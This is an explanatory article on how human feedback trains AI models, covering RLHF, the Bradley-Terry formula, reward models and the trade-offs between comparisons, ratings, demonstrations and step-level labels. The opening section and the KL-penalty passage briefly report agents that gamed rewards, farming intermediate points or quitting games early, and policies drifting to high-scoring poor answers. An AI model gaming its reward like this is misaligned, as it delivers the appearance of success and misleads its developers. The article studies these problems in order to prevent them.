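# Form and content of human feedback used to train and oversee AI models

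## What human feedback is and how it trains a model

Human feedback is any information a person gives about an AI model's output that developers use to train, correct or approve the model. A person who gives feedback is called a rater, and may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user. The best-known use of feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied RLHF to its InstructGPT model in 2022, and the method became widely known with ChatGPT.

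The method addresses a problem that predates chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, computed by a rule that somebody has to write. Such rules often fail to capture the goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. It is hard to see what rule could score a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. In 2011, two groups independently proposed that a program could infer its goal from people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats a 2017 experiment on Atari games as the main starting point of the modern method. Researchers later applied the method to language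 models.

### One prompt, from two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models. In the example, someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the other, which began "As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa" and advised checking a recent source, since office-holders change.

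Two different models wrote those answers. In a training run, both would normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Models phrase things differently, and Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that judgements of text like a model's own are more useful for training that model.

By then the model has gone through two rounds of training. The first, pretraining, uses a huge body of text to teach it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. When Lambert gave one such base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and the structure of the Gregorian calendar. In the second round, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to many prompts.

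The rater then sees the prompt with both answers and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale allows a tie. Some early projects used eight points to rule out ties, but still reduced the result to "A" or "B" for training. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

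Raters can't judge the millions of answers a model produces during training, so developers use a few thousand records of raters' choices to train a stand-in, called the reward model. It is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for any pair of prompt and answer. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices, which requires a rule connecting scores to choices.

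### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual rule dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If A scores 1 point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so a rater should pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

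Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For the earlier pair with a gap of 1, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 0.73. If the rater did pick A, training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 (1 minus 0.73). If the rater picked B, training pushes the gap in the other direction, in proportion to 0.73. Surprising judgements move the scores most, so a mistaken click on an easy pair does more harm than one on a close call.

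The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no predictions, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Scores also don't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt, because raters only compared answers to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that a single number can capture everything that makes an answer good, and that all raters share that number. Liu and colleagues describe versions that loosen this assumption a little by multiplying the gap by a different factor for each rater. A factor of 2 raises the 73% to 88%, and a factor of 0 lowers it to 50%, which means the rater chooses at random.

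### From scores to a changed model

In the last step the language model itself changes. In this role its name is the policy, a term for any rule that produces outputs. The policy writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years mostly one called proximal policy optimization, PPO) shifts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

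average reward − τ × (distance from the starting policy)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the policy's answers have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it began as. The number τ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy can drift into text unlike anything the raters saw, where the scores are unreliable, and settle on answers that score well and read badly.

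The penalty weight τ matters a great deal. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores 1 point higher, the better answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when τ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when τ is 0.1. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much a modest difference in score can change the probabilities.

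Developers often repeat this process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Lambert counts 14 batches of comparisons for Meta's Llama 2.

RLHF in this full form is one route among several:

- Imitation, the supervised fine-tuning described above, trains the model directly on answers that people have written.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model: it turns the exp(r/τ) relation round, so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains on the comparisons directly.
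- A person overseeing a deployed system can correct it, stop it or approve its next step, which changes what happens at once and may also yield training data.

### Form, content, level, focus and medium

The PRISM comparison doesn't show why the winning answer won. That answer had the right name, but it was also a full sentence, longer, and more cautious. The reward model has to learn which of these mattered from other comparisons, or it will get this wrong. Asking for feedback differently would have produced different information. The table uses the Ramaphosa answer to show five possible changes to the request, one at a time.

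| Aspect | Meaning | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The kind of answer the rater gives | "Better than the other one" | A rewritten version without the advice at the end |
| Content | The information the feedback carries | "Too long" | "Stop after the name" |
| Level | How much of the output one judgement covers | The whole answer | The name alone |
| Focus | The quality the rater judges | Accuracy | Brevity |
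| Medium | The channel for the output or the feedback | The rater reads the answer and clicks | The rater hears it from a voice assistant and replies aloud |

Changing the focus alone can reverse the verdict. A rater judging accuracy would prefer the answer that names Ramaphosa, but one judging brevity would probably prefer the two-word answer "Jacob Zuma". So when two teams both report that they "collected comparisons", we learn the form of their feedback and little else, and their data may push a model in opposite directions. Form and content are not fully independent, though, because a bare comparison can convey very little content, whereas a critique, which is feedback in ordinary language, can identify a fault and suggest how to fix it.

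### Reliability and validity

Whatever feedback a team asks for, it will want to know whether the judgements are reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistent judgements are between raters, or for one rater over time. Validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure.

Ten raters asked to pick the more accurate answer might all, without noticing, pick the longer one. If the long, careful answer to the South African question names Ramaphosa and the short one names Zuma, they all choose Ramaphosa. If the names are swapped, they all choose Zuma. Their reliability is perfect, but their validity as judges of accuracy is poor, and they were right the first time only by luck. Ten raters who look up the answer but occasionally press the wrong button would agree less and be more useful, because a majority vote removes most of their slips but cannot remove an error that all the raters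 share.

### The framework of Metz and colleagues

Researchers in robotics, game-playing and language modelling have long studied feedback under different names. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) drew on 141 papers to build a single scheme with nine dimensions along which feedback varies and seven criteria for its quality. They group both the dimensions and the criteria by whether they concern the human, the interface or the model.

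Among the human-centred dimensions is intent: a rater may evaluate what the system did, instruct it in what to do, or describe something more general, such as a rule for cleaning wooden surfaces. Another is engagement, meaning whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a request. A thumbs-down that nobody asked for probably marks a strong reaction, and the silence of all the other users is hard to interpret. The interface-centred group includes the difference between absolute feedback on one output and relative feedback on several. In the model-centred group are the number of options open to the rater and what Metz and colleagues call temporal granularity, which is level in the sense used above. (Their "content level" is something else, the difference between judging a particular case and judging a general feature.)

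The quality criteria are more useful for someone planning to collect feedback, because they conflict with each other. For the person giving it, feedback should be easy to give and expressive enough to convey what they mean. The interface should record how uncertain the rater was and what the judgement depended on. For the model, feedback should be precise (low variance over repeated measurements), unbiased (low systematic error) and informative. Precision and unbiasedness are close to reliability and validity, and they need different checks. Asking the same question twice gives an estimate of variance, but detecting bias requires a reference set with known answers.

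Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be among the most consistent kinds of feedback, because the rater sees both options and has few choices to make. Someone writing a demonstration from scratch can choose from an enormous range of answers, so two people will rarely produce the same one, but a demonstration lets an expert express far more than a comparison does. These expectations come from the literature and general reasoning. The framework helps identify what a feedback design has left open, but it does not measure which design trains the better model.

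### Where human judgement still enters in 2026

Much training now uses no human raters. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result and return a 1 or a 0, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, the vast majority of agent training works this way, with test suites deciding whether a task is complete. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, written lists of criteria that a second AI model marks one by one. Rubrics extend the method to answers a program can't check, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, training then depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking. AI models also make comparisons in place of human raters. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert says a human comparison costs 1 to 10 dollars or more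 and an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

Models have replaced people more for some kinds of feedback than for others. Model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones for fine-tuning, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. For comparisons between answers, academic studies often find AI judgements about as good as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some later work got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Evaluation still needs human labels to check automatic judges against, since these judges are useful only if their verdicts track those of people. Users have also become a source of feedback. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that extracts comments from users' sessions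 with an agent and trains on them, because tests miss much of what users want.

Liu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards complement RLHF and do not replace it, because a checker captures only a narrow part of quality and leaves out tone, safety and helpfulness. That seems right, but it applies less to AI judges, which can at least try to assess those qualities. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has less noise and more bias. The ten raters who preferred length show that human data is sometimes biased too. How much human judgement goes into the newest models is not public, and Lambert, who has trained several open models, describes the exact balance as unknown.

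## Choosing the kind of judgement to ask for

A rater who has just read the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa could choose between it and a rival (a comparison), put it in order with several others (a ranking), give it a mark (a rating), write a new answer (a demonstration), or edit the existing one (a correction). The form of feedback determines how long the rater's work takes and limits what the learner (the reward model, or whatever else trains on the feedback) can infer.

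### What each form involves

In a comparison, the rater sees both outputs together and makes one decision, from which the learner can infer only that the chosen output is better than the other. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues timed 15 experts in Chinese painting as they compared pairs of paintings on five qualities. Their median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair. Material that needs closer study takes longer. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), volunteers spent an average of 148 seconds on each pair of charts, though they also rated each chart before comparing the two. Comparisons typically go wrong when raters base their choice on the most noticeable difference.

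A ranking puts three or more outputs in order. Four ranked answers give six pairs for training, and the rater reads each answer once instead of three times. However, raters often know which answer is best and which is worst but guess at the order of the rest, and the data doesn't distinguish these guesses from other judgements. Comparing groups can still produce better results than comparing pairs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users spent 21 minutes with an interactive tool for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise tool. The group tool led to policies with 61% more reward on average, and to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions.

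A rating is a mark on a fixed scale. On the five-point scale that Lambert gives as an example, 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 3 means acceptable but nothing special. The learner can infer from a rating how good an output is in itself, so ratings allow comparisons between answers to different prompts. Zhao's experts had median rating times of 12 to 46 seconds per painting. The usual problem is that people use the scale differently. Although these experts had reference paintings for the score levels beside them throughout, their average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of marks at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another.

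To give a demonstration, a person does the task, and the learner infers that the result is about as good as anything that person could have done instead. A demonstration takes as long as the task itself, and its quality is limited by the person's skill. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

A correction changes an existing output, for example by editing a sentence or pushing a robot's arm aside. It is evidence that the new version is better than the old. It is much weaker evidence that the unchanged parts were fine, since a rater who fixes a wrong date may have missed a wrong name. Corrections are quick when an output is nearly right, but fixing a bad output can take longer than starting again.

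### Feedback as a choice between options

A team that collects several forms needs some way to interpret them together. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the higher its reward:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

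Here c is the option the person chose, and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option represents. β describes how reliably the person picks high-reward options, with β = 0 meaning a random choice.

In a comparison the set contains just the two outputs, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap multiplied by β.

A correction is harder to interpret, because nobody showed the person a list of options. Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup of coffee over a laptop. The person could leave it alone, nudge it or push it well clear. Each option stands for a whole movement, so the learner needs a rule that turns a push at one moment into a new path. Jeon and colleagues bend the planned path smoothly so that it passes through the new point. If the three resulting paths have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1, the predicted probabilities of the person choosing them are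 about 9%, 24% and 67%. With β at 3, the big push has a probability of about 95%. After observing a push, the learner gives more weight to reward functions under which that push was a likely choice. The learner can treat an edited text more simply, as a comparison in which the person preferred the new version to the old.

The same formula shows why demonstrations can be so informative. It treats a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, so a single demonstration counts as preferred to every alternative. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug. A demonstrated route can show both that the robot should reach the goal and that it should avoid the rug, while a comparison of two routes that both end at the goal can show only that it should avoid the rug.

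The formula assumes that the learner knows which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one simulation, the best route avoided a patch of lava and never reached the goal square. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they demonstrated a long one through lava, and the learner drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward. Many of the mismatches in the other simulations did no harm, but in the worst cases the learner moved towards the opposite of the true reward. Written demonstrations carry a similar risk, since a rater may leave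 out a fact because they don't know it.

The learner also has to assume a value for β, and developers have often used the same value for every form of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting β too high does much more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a person mistakenly makes a choice that earns 1 point less reward than the best option. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of at most 0.37 when β is 1 and at most 0.007 when β is 5, so a learner that sets β too high nearly rules out the true reward function after one mistake. To avoid this, the researchers ask people for feedback on a goal that the developers already know, and fit β separately for each form.

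A deeper objection is that people's choices may not reflect any underlying reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a settled opinion, or make one up on the spot. The wording of the question also affects their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a question that steered people towards the total reward within a clip made their comparisons better fit a model based on that total. Another rewording, tried in a task with chance outcomes, worsened the fit to its intended model.

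### How much information a judgement can carry

When a rater picks one of N options, the choice provides at most log₂(N) bits of information. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Judgement | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison without ties | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison with a tie option | 3 | 1.6 bits |
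| Picking the best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 bits |

A ranking of four items contains six pairwise comparisons but fewer than six bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

Real judgements carry less information, partly because people make mistakes. A rater who picks the better of two answers 90% of the time conveys about 0.53 bits per comparison. At 73%, the rate the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a gap of 1 point, a rater conveys 0.16 bits, so it takes at least six such judgements to match one perfect comparison. Ratings also lose information when people use only part of the scale. A rater who gives only 4s and 5s conveys at most 1 bit per rating. Some of the remaining information is about how strict the rater is, because a 3 from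 a harsh rater may mean the same as a 4 from a generous one.

A demonstration has no comparable limit on how much information it can carry. A hundred-word answer is one of an enormous number of possible texts, but most of its information is about wording that could have been different without making the answer worse. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose well, but less informative when people made many mistakes, even with the same β for both forms.

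### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

An answer that gets a higher rating than another does not always win when the two are compared directly. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, comparisons of the same answers with "equal" as an option. Over 500 human comparisons, the two methods gave the same verdict only 40.6% of the time.

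That figure overstates the conflict, because in 45% of cases one form produced a tie and the other a winner. The answer with the higher rating lost the comparison in about 14% of cases. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one rater's comparison matched the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the same way gives about 63%. Changing the form therefore altered the verdict about as often as changing the rater did, and much of the inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement over answers of similar quality.

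Their training experiment, which is harder to explain away, used one reward model trained on ratings and another trained on comparisons. Both kinds of feedback came from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive at that scale. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 candidate answers to each prompt. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. The large advantage of comparisons appeared only when the test was also a comparison, so a team that trains and tests with the same form of feedback may overestimate its progress.

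In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement. Their raters marked two answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness marks correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90. The order of the questions probably contributed, because someone who has just given a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the 2. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness mark, the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record these differences.

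Zhao and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence, because the same experts judged the same 150 paintings by both rating and comparison. They rated all the paintings first and, after two days' rest, compared about half of the possible pairs within each category. On a scale where 1 means that all experts produce the same order, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts in a panel agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared them directly, but on only 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues converted their ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. These results support the expectation in the 2024 framework by Metz, Lindner and colleagues that comparisons are among the most consistent forms of feedback. Rating the paintings first may have increased agreement on the comparisons, since the experts already knew the paintings when they began comparing them.

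Comparing produced more agreement than rating but took far longer, about 108 expert-hours in total against about 7. For each expert, that is more than seven hours against roughly half an hour. The order derived from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the order from all five experts' comparisons. The order derived from three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.91 with the order from the full panel's ratings. These correlations measure how stable each form is against its own full panel, and don't show which order is closer to the truth. But they suggest that for a fixed amount of expert time, ratings from several people may be the better choice. Zhao and colleagues probably also collected more comparisons than they needed. When they used an AI model's judgements to simulate collecting fewer, the resulting order stopped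 improving much well before the number they used.

Inconsistent ratings can still train a policy. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviours with nearly the same true reward, yet policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on consistent, simulated ratings.

### Ties and strength of preference

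Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that raters couldn't avoid choosing. Raters picked from six grades, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked the pair as having no valid answer. The drawback is that raters forced to choose between equally good answers choose at random, and their choices look like preferences. To guard against this, the researchers had several people, usually three to five, judge each pair. The averaged preference was about zero in 22% of the pairs, and they dropped those from training.

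Zhao's experts had a tie button. Some never used it, while one used it for about a quarter of pairs, and those who used it more agreed less with their colleagues. Some of their ties probably hid real differences. Still, a tie button seems safer when only one person judges each pair, because nothing else would show which choices were guesses.

Ties are also useful data, though the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no place for them. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before training, and the people in their study had called 30.9% of pairs equal. An extension by the statistician Roger Davidson keeps them by adding a third outcome:

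P(tie) = ν·exp((rA + rB)/2) / [exp(rA) + exp(rB) + ν·exp((rA + rB)/2)]

The number ν reflects how readily raters call two outputs equal. With ν = 1, equally good outputs tie a third of the time, and outputs 2 points apart tie about a quarter of the time. Training on a recorded tie therefore moves the two scores closer together.

Strength of preference is also worth keeping. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training a reward model on their comparisons, and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to pick the better answer. The plain version, which ignored strength, scored 91.5, as did a version that required a wider gap in score for stronger preferences. The third version multiplied the training loss by the strength, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", and it scored 92.7. A model trained to predict the helpfulness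 marks scored 93.0, and training that model further on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7. That last gain of 0.7 is suggestive at best on a test of this size. The 92.7 and 93.0 scores are close, which supports their conclusion that the form of the judgement matters less than using everything the rater recorded.

Ratings can show whether an answer is good enough to use, a practical advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. The model trained on ratings produced scores mostly between 0 and 4 (the original ratings minus 1), where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which don't show whether an answer meets a given standard. A team that wants to discard every training example below some standard therefore needs ratings, or at least some rated examples to fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order paintings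 and set the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. It makes sense to store the scores raters enter, because they can be reduced to a winner later but can't be recovered from one.

### Training with several forms together

To combine forms of judgement in the choice formula, the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the choices, using the β for each form. This assumes that the judgements are independent once the reward is fixed. The learner can also calculate which form would reduce its uncertainty most, allowing for the effort or expense of each, and request that form next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best form to request early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons became better later for fine adjustments. They add that when people may choose the form themselves, their choice of form is also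 evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thought the plan could not be fixed.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). They used ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and highway driving, and six forms of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole cluster of similar situations) and comparisons between such clusters. A program generated all the feedback from each task's known reward and from policies that already performed well. For each form, they trained a reward model on 10,000 items, usually clips of up to 50 steps, then trained a policy on that reward model.

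Other forms of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. The two descriptive forms generally did best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models built on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those built on descriptions. A reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. On one task the policy was mediocre even though the reward model's scores closely tracked the true reward, and on another the policy came close to expert level despite inaccurate scores.

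To combine the forms, they averaged the predictions of all six reward models. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run, the average matched the best single form. On Walker2d, in which a robot learns to walk, it did no better than a typical single form and sometimes did worse. Giving more weight to the models with less uncertainty did not remove these failures. Preliminary runs suggested that combining a chosen subset of forms works better than combining all six.

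These results show that a learner can use many forms of feedback, but not which form a team should pay for, because 10,000 human demonstrations would cost far more than 10,000 clicks, and few people could score a cluster of robot states. The simulated corrections came from a near-expert policy, and the program kept only those that improved the reward. A known reward is also an imperfect standard. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), AI judges ranking simulated spacecraft landings were essentially perfect at telling a crash from another outcome. But they agreed with the hand-written reward only 62–66% of the time on whether coming to rest was better than running out of time, partly because that reward included details outside the stated goal.

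### Matching the form to the task

| Situation | Form | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't yet do the task | Demonstrations | The raters do the task well, and a modest number of examples will get the model started |
| Outputs are nearly right, with faults in a few places | Corrections | Editing is quicker than rewriting, and raters check the whole output |
| Raters can recognise good work but not produce it | Comparisons, with strength of preference | The outputs are close in quality and the order matters more than the level |
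| Several short outputs fit on one screen | Ranking, or picking the best | Raters can take them all in at once |
| The team must decide whether an output is good enough | Ratings | Raters have examples of each mark, and several people rate each output |

When both order and level matter, the results from HelpSteer2-Preference and the painting study suggest rating every output, then asking for comparisons only between those with equal or nearly equal marks. This saves time because comparisons are slower than ratings, and the scale already separates the other pairs. If the team also needs to know what is wrong with an output, a correction is the only one of these forms that helps, though a written critique may do better.

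The time each form of judgement takes depends heavily on the material, so a small timed pilot is worth running first. The same raters can judge a few dozen outputs in two forms, including some outputs whose quality the team already knows. The team can then compare the number of correct distinctions per hour, since a form with quicker judgements can be less efficient overall if many of them are wrong.

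## Choosing how much of the output each judgement covers

In most of the studies so far, a rater gave one judgement on a whole painting, chart or short answer. A longer output can be mostly right and still contain a serious fault, and a single judgement doesn't show where the fault is. Working out which parts of an output led to its reward is called the credit assignment problem, and its difficulty depends heavily on how much of the output each judgement covers.

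Suppose a school orders 4 boxes of pencils at $6 each and 5 packs of notebooks at $10 each. Delivery costs $6, and the shop takes 15% off the whole bill. Four classes share the cost equally, and each has already paid $5. Asked how much each class still owes, a model writes:

1. The pencils cost 4 × 6 = 24.
2. The notebooks cost 5 × 10 = 50.
3. Together they cost 24 + 50 = 74.
4. With delivery, the bill is 74 + 6 = 80.
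5. The discount is 15% of 80.
6. 15% of 80 is 8.
7. The reduced bill is 80 − 8 = 72.
8. Each class's share is 72 ÷ 4 = 18.
9. Each class has paid 5, so it owes 18 − 5 = 13.
10. The answer is $13.

Step 6 is wrong because 15% of 80 is 12, so each class owes $12. Steps 7 to 10 contain no new mistakes but carry the wrong number through to the end.

### What the learner can infer

| Feedback | What the rater records | What the learner can infer |
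|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer label | "Wrong" | At least one of the ten steps is wrong |
| Step label | "The first error is in step 6" | Steps 1 to 5 are right and step 6 is wrong |
| Marked span | The "8" in step 6, marked as a miscalculation | Step 6 attempted the right calculation but got the wrong number |

For a ten-step solution, the verdict "wrong" fits 1,023 patterns of right and wrong steps, which is every combination except ten right ones. The first error can be in any of the ten steps, so identifying that step adds at most 3.3 bits of information to the verdict.

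In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a low reward at the end makes every step of the solution less likely, including the five good ones. Over many solutions this partly evens out, because the good steps also appear in solutions that succeed. PPO speeds this up with a second model, the value model, which predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. A sharp fall in its prediction after step 6 would locate the error. But if the only feedback is on whole answers, the value model has to learn where errors occur from that feedback.

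A team that collects step labels also needs a rule for how to label steps 7 to 10. Raters could mark them wrong because the solution has already gone wrong, mark them right because each follows from the one before, or stop labelling at step 6.

### The levels in order

| Level | What one judgement covers | In the school example | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | Words or numbers that the rater marks | The "8" in step 6 | Raters draw the edges in different places |
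| Sentence | One sentence | "15% of 80 is 8" is false | One sentence can mix true and false claims |
| Reasoning step | One move in a solution | Step 6 is the first error | A step can be correct and useless |
| Whole answer | Everything the model wrote in reply | $13 is wrong | The verdict doesn't locate the fault |
| Conversation | Several turns | The user questions the $13, gets $12 and rates the exchange | The rating mixes the mistake with the repair |
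| Run of actions | Everything an agent does during a task | An agent works out the bill, orders the supplies and invoices the classes | The cause of a failure may lie far back |

A study can collect judgements at several levels. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlight passages they like in green and passages they dislike in red, and tick a reason for each. They decide how long a highlight should be by imagining that they are directing someone else's attention to what they liked or disliked. They then assess each answer as a whole and choose between the two answers.

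### Rewards for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether locating faults helps a model learn. In their first experiment, on toxic language, an existing classifier trained on human judgements scored text written by GPT-2. One version of the model received a single reward at the end of each text, and another received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in where the reward arrived. The researchers sampled four texts per prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged these scores across prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards.

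Wu and colleagues' second experiment used human feedback on answers to ambiguous factual questions. Raters marked spans that were irrelevant or repetitive and spans with incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted any missing information. They seldom agreed on the exact edges of a span but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore turned the factual spans into sentence labels and the irrelevant ones into labels on parts of sentences, split at commas and semicolons. Missing information remained a judgement on the whole answer. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. For comparison, they also had the same raters judge pairs of answers and trained an ordinary reward model on those judgements.

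On 200 test questions, raters preferred the answer from the fine-grained model 61 times and the one from the comparison-trained model 49 times, and called the rest equal. Chance could easily produce that gap. The advantage was clearer on particular faults. The fine-grained model made fewer factual errors, and its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. But the experiment changed what raters judged as well as how much text each judgement covered, since they looked for three named faults instead of judging overall quality. That change probably accounts for some of the gain, because the reward models for completeness and overall preference both judged whole answers, yet the first matched raters' verdicts on 70.9% of pairs and the second on 57.2%.

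### Process and outcome feedback

Process feedback covers each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome feedback covers only the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems like the one about the school order. In the outcome version, the model attempted each problem many times and learned from the attempts that reached the right number. In the process version, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The two versions got the final answer wrong about equally often, on 23.5% of problems for the outcome version and 22.3% for the process version.

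The two versions differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, raters found a mistake in 19.8% from the outcome version and 11.4% from the process version. One solution stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the correct number of face masks.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models at both levels. To label steps, raters compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. When the reward models were used to choose among 96 solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the step-level model and 14.8% with the outcome model. Among solutions with right answers, the rate of reasoning mistakes fell to 3.5% with the step-level model and 4.4% with the outcome model. The outcome model's predictions matched raters' step labels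 85% of the time, but matched labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion on MATH, a set of harder problems. Raters labelled each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on it scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If it gave step 6 of the school solution a probability of 0.1 and the other nine 0.98 each, the solution would score 0.08, compared with 0.82 if all ten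 steps had 0.98.

Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-level model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of a model trained on outcomes. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per problem, the step-level model scored 72.9% and the outcome model scored 63.8%.

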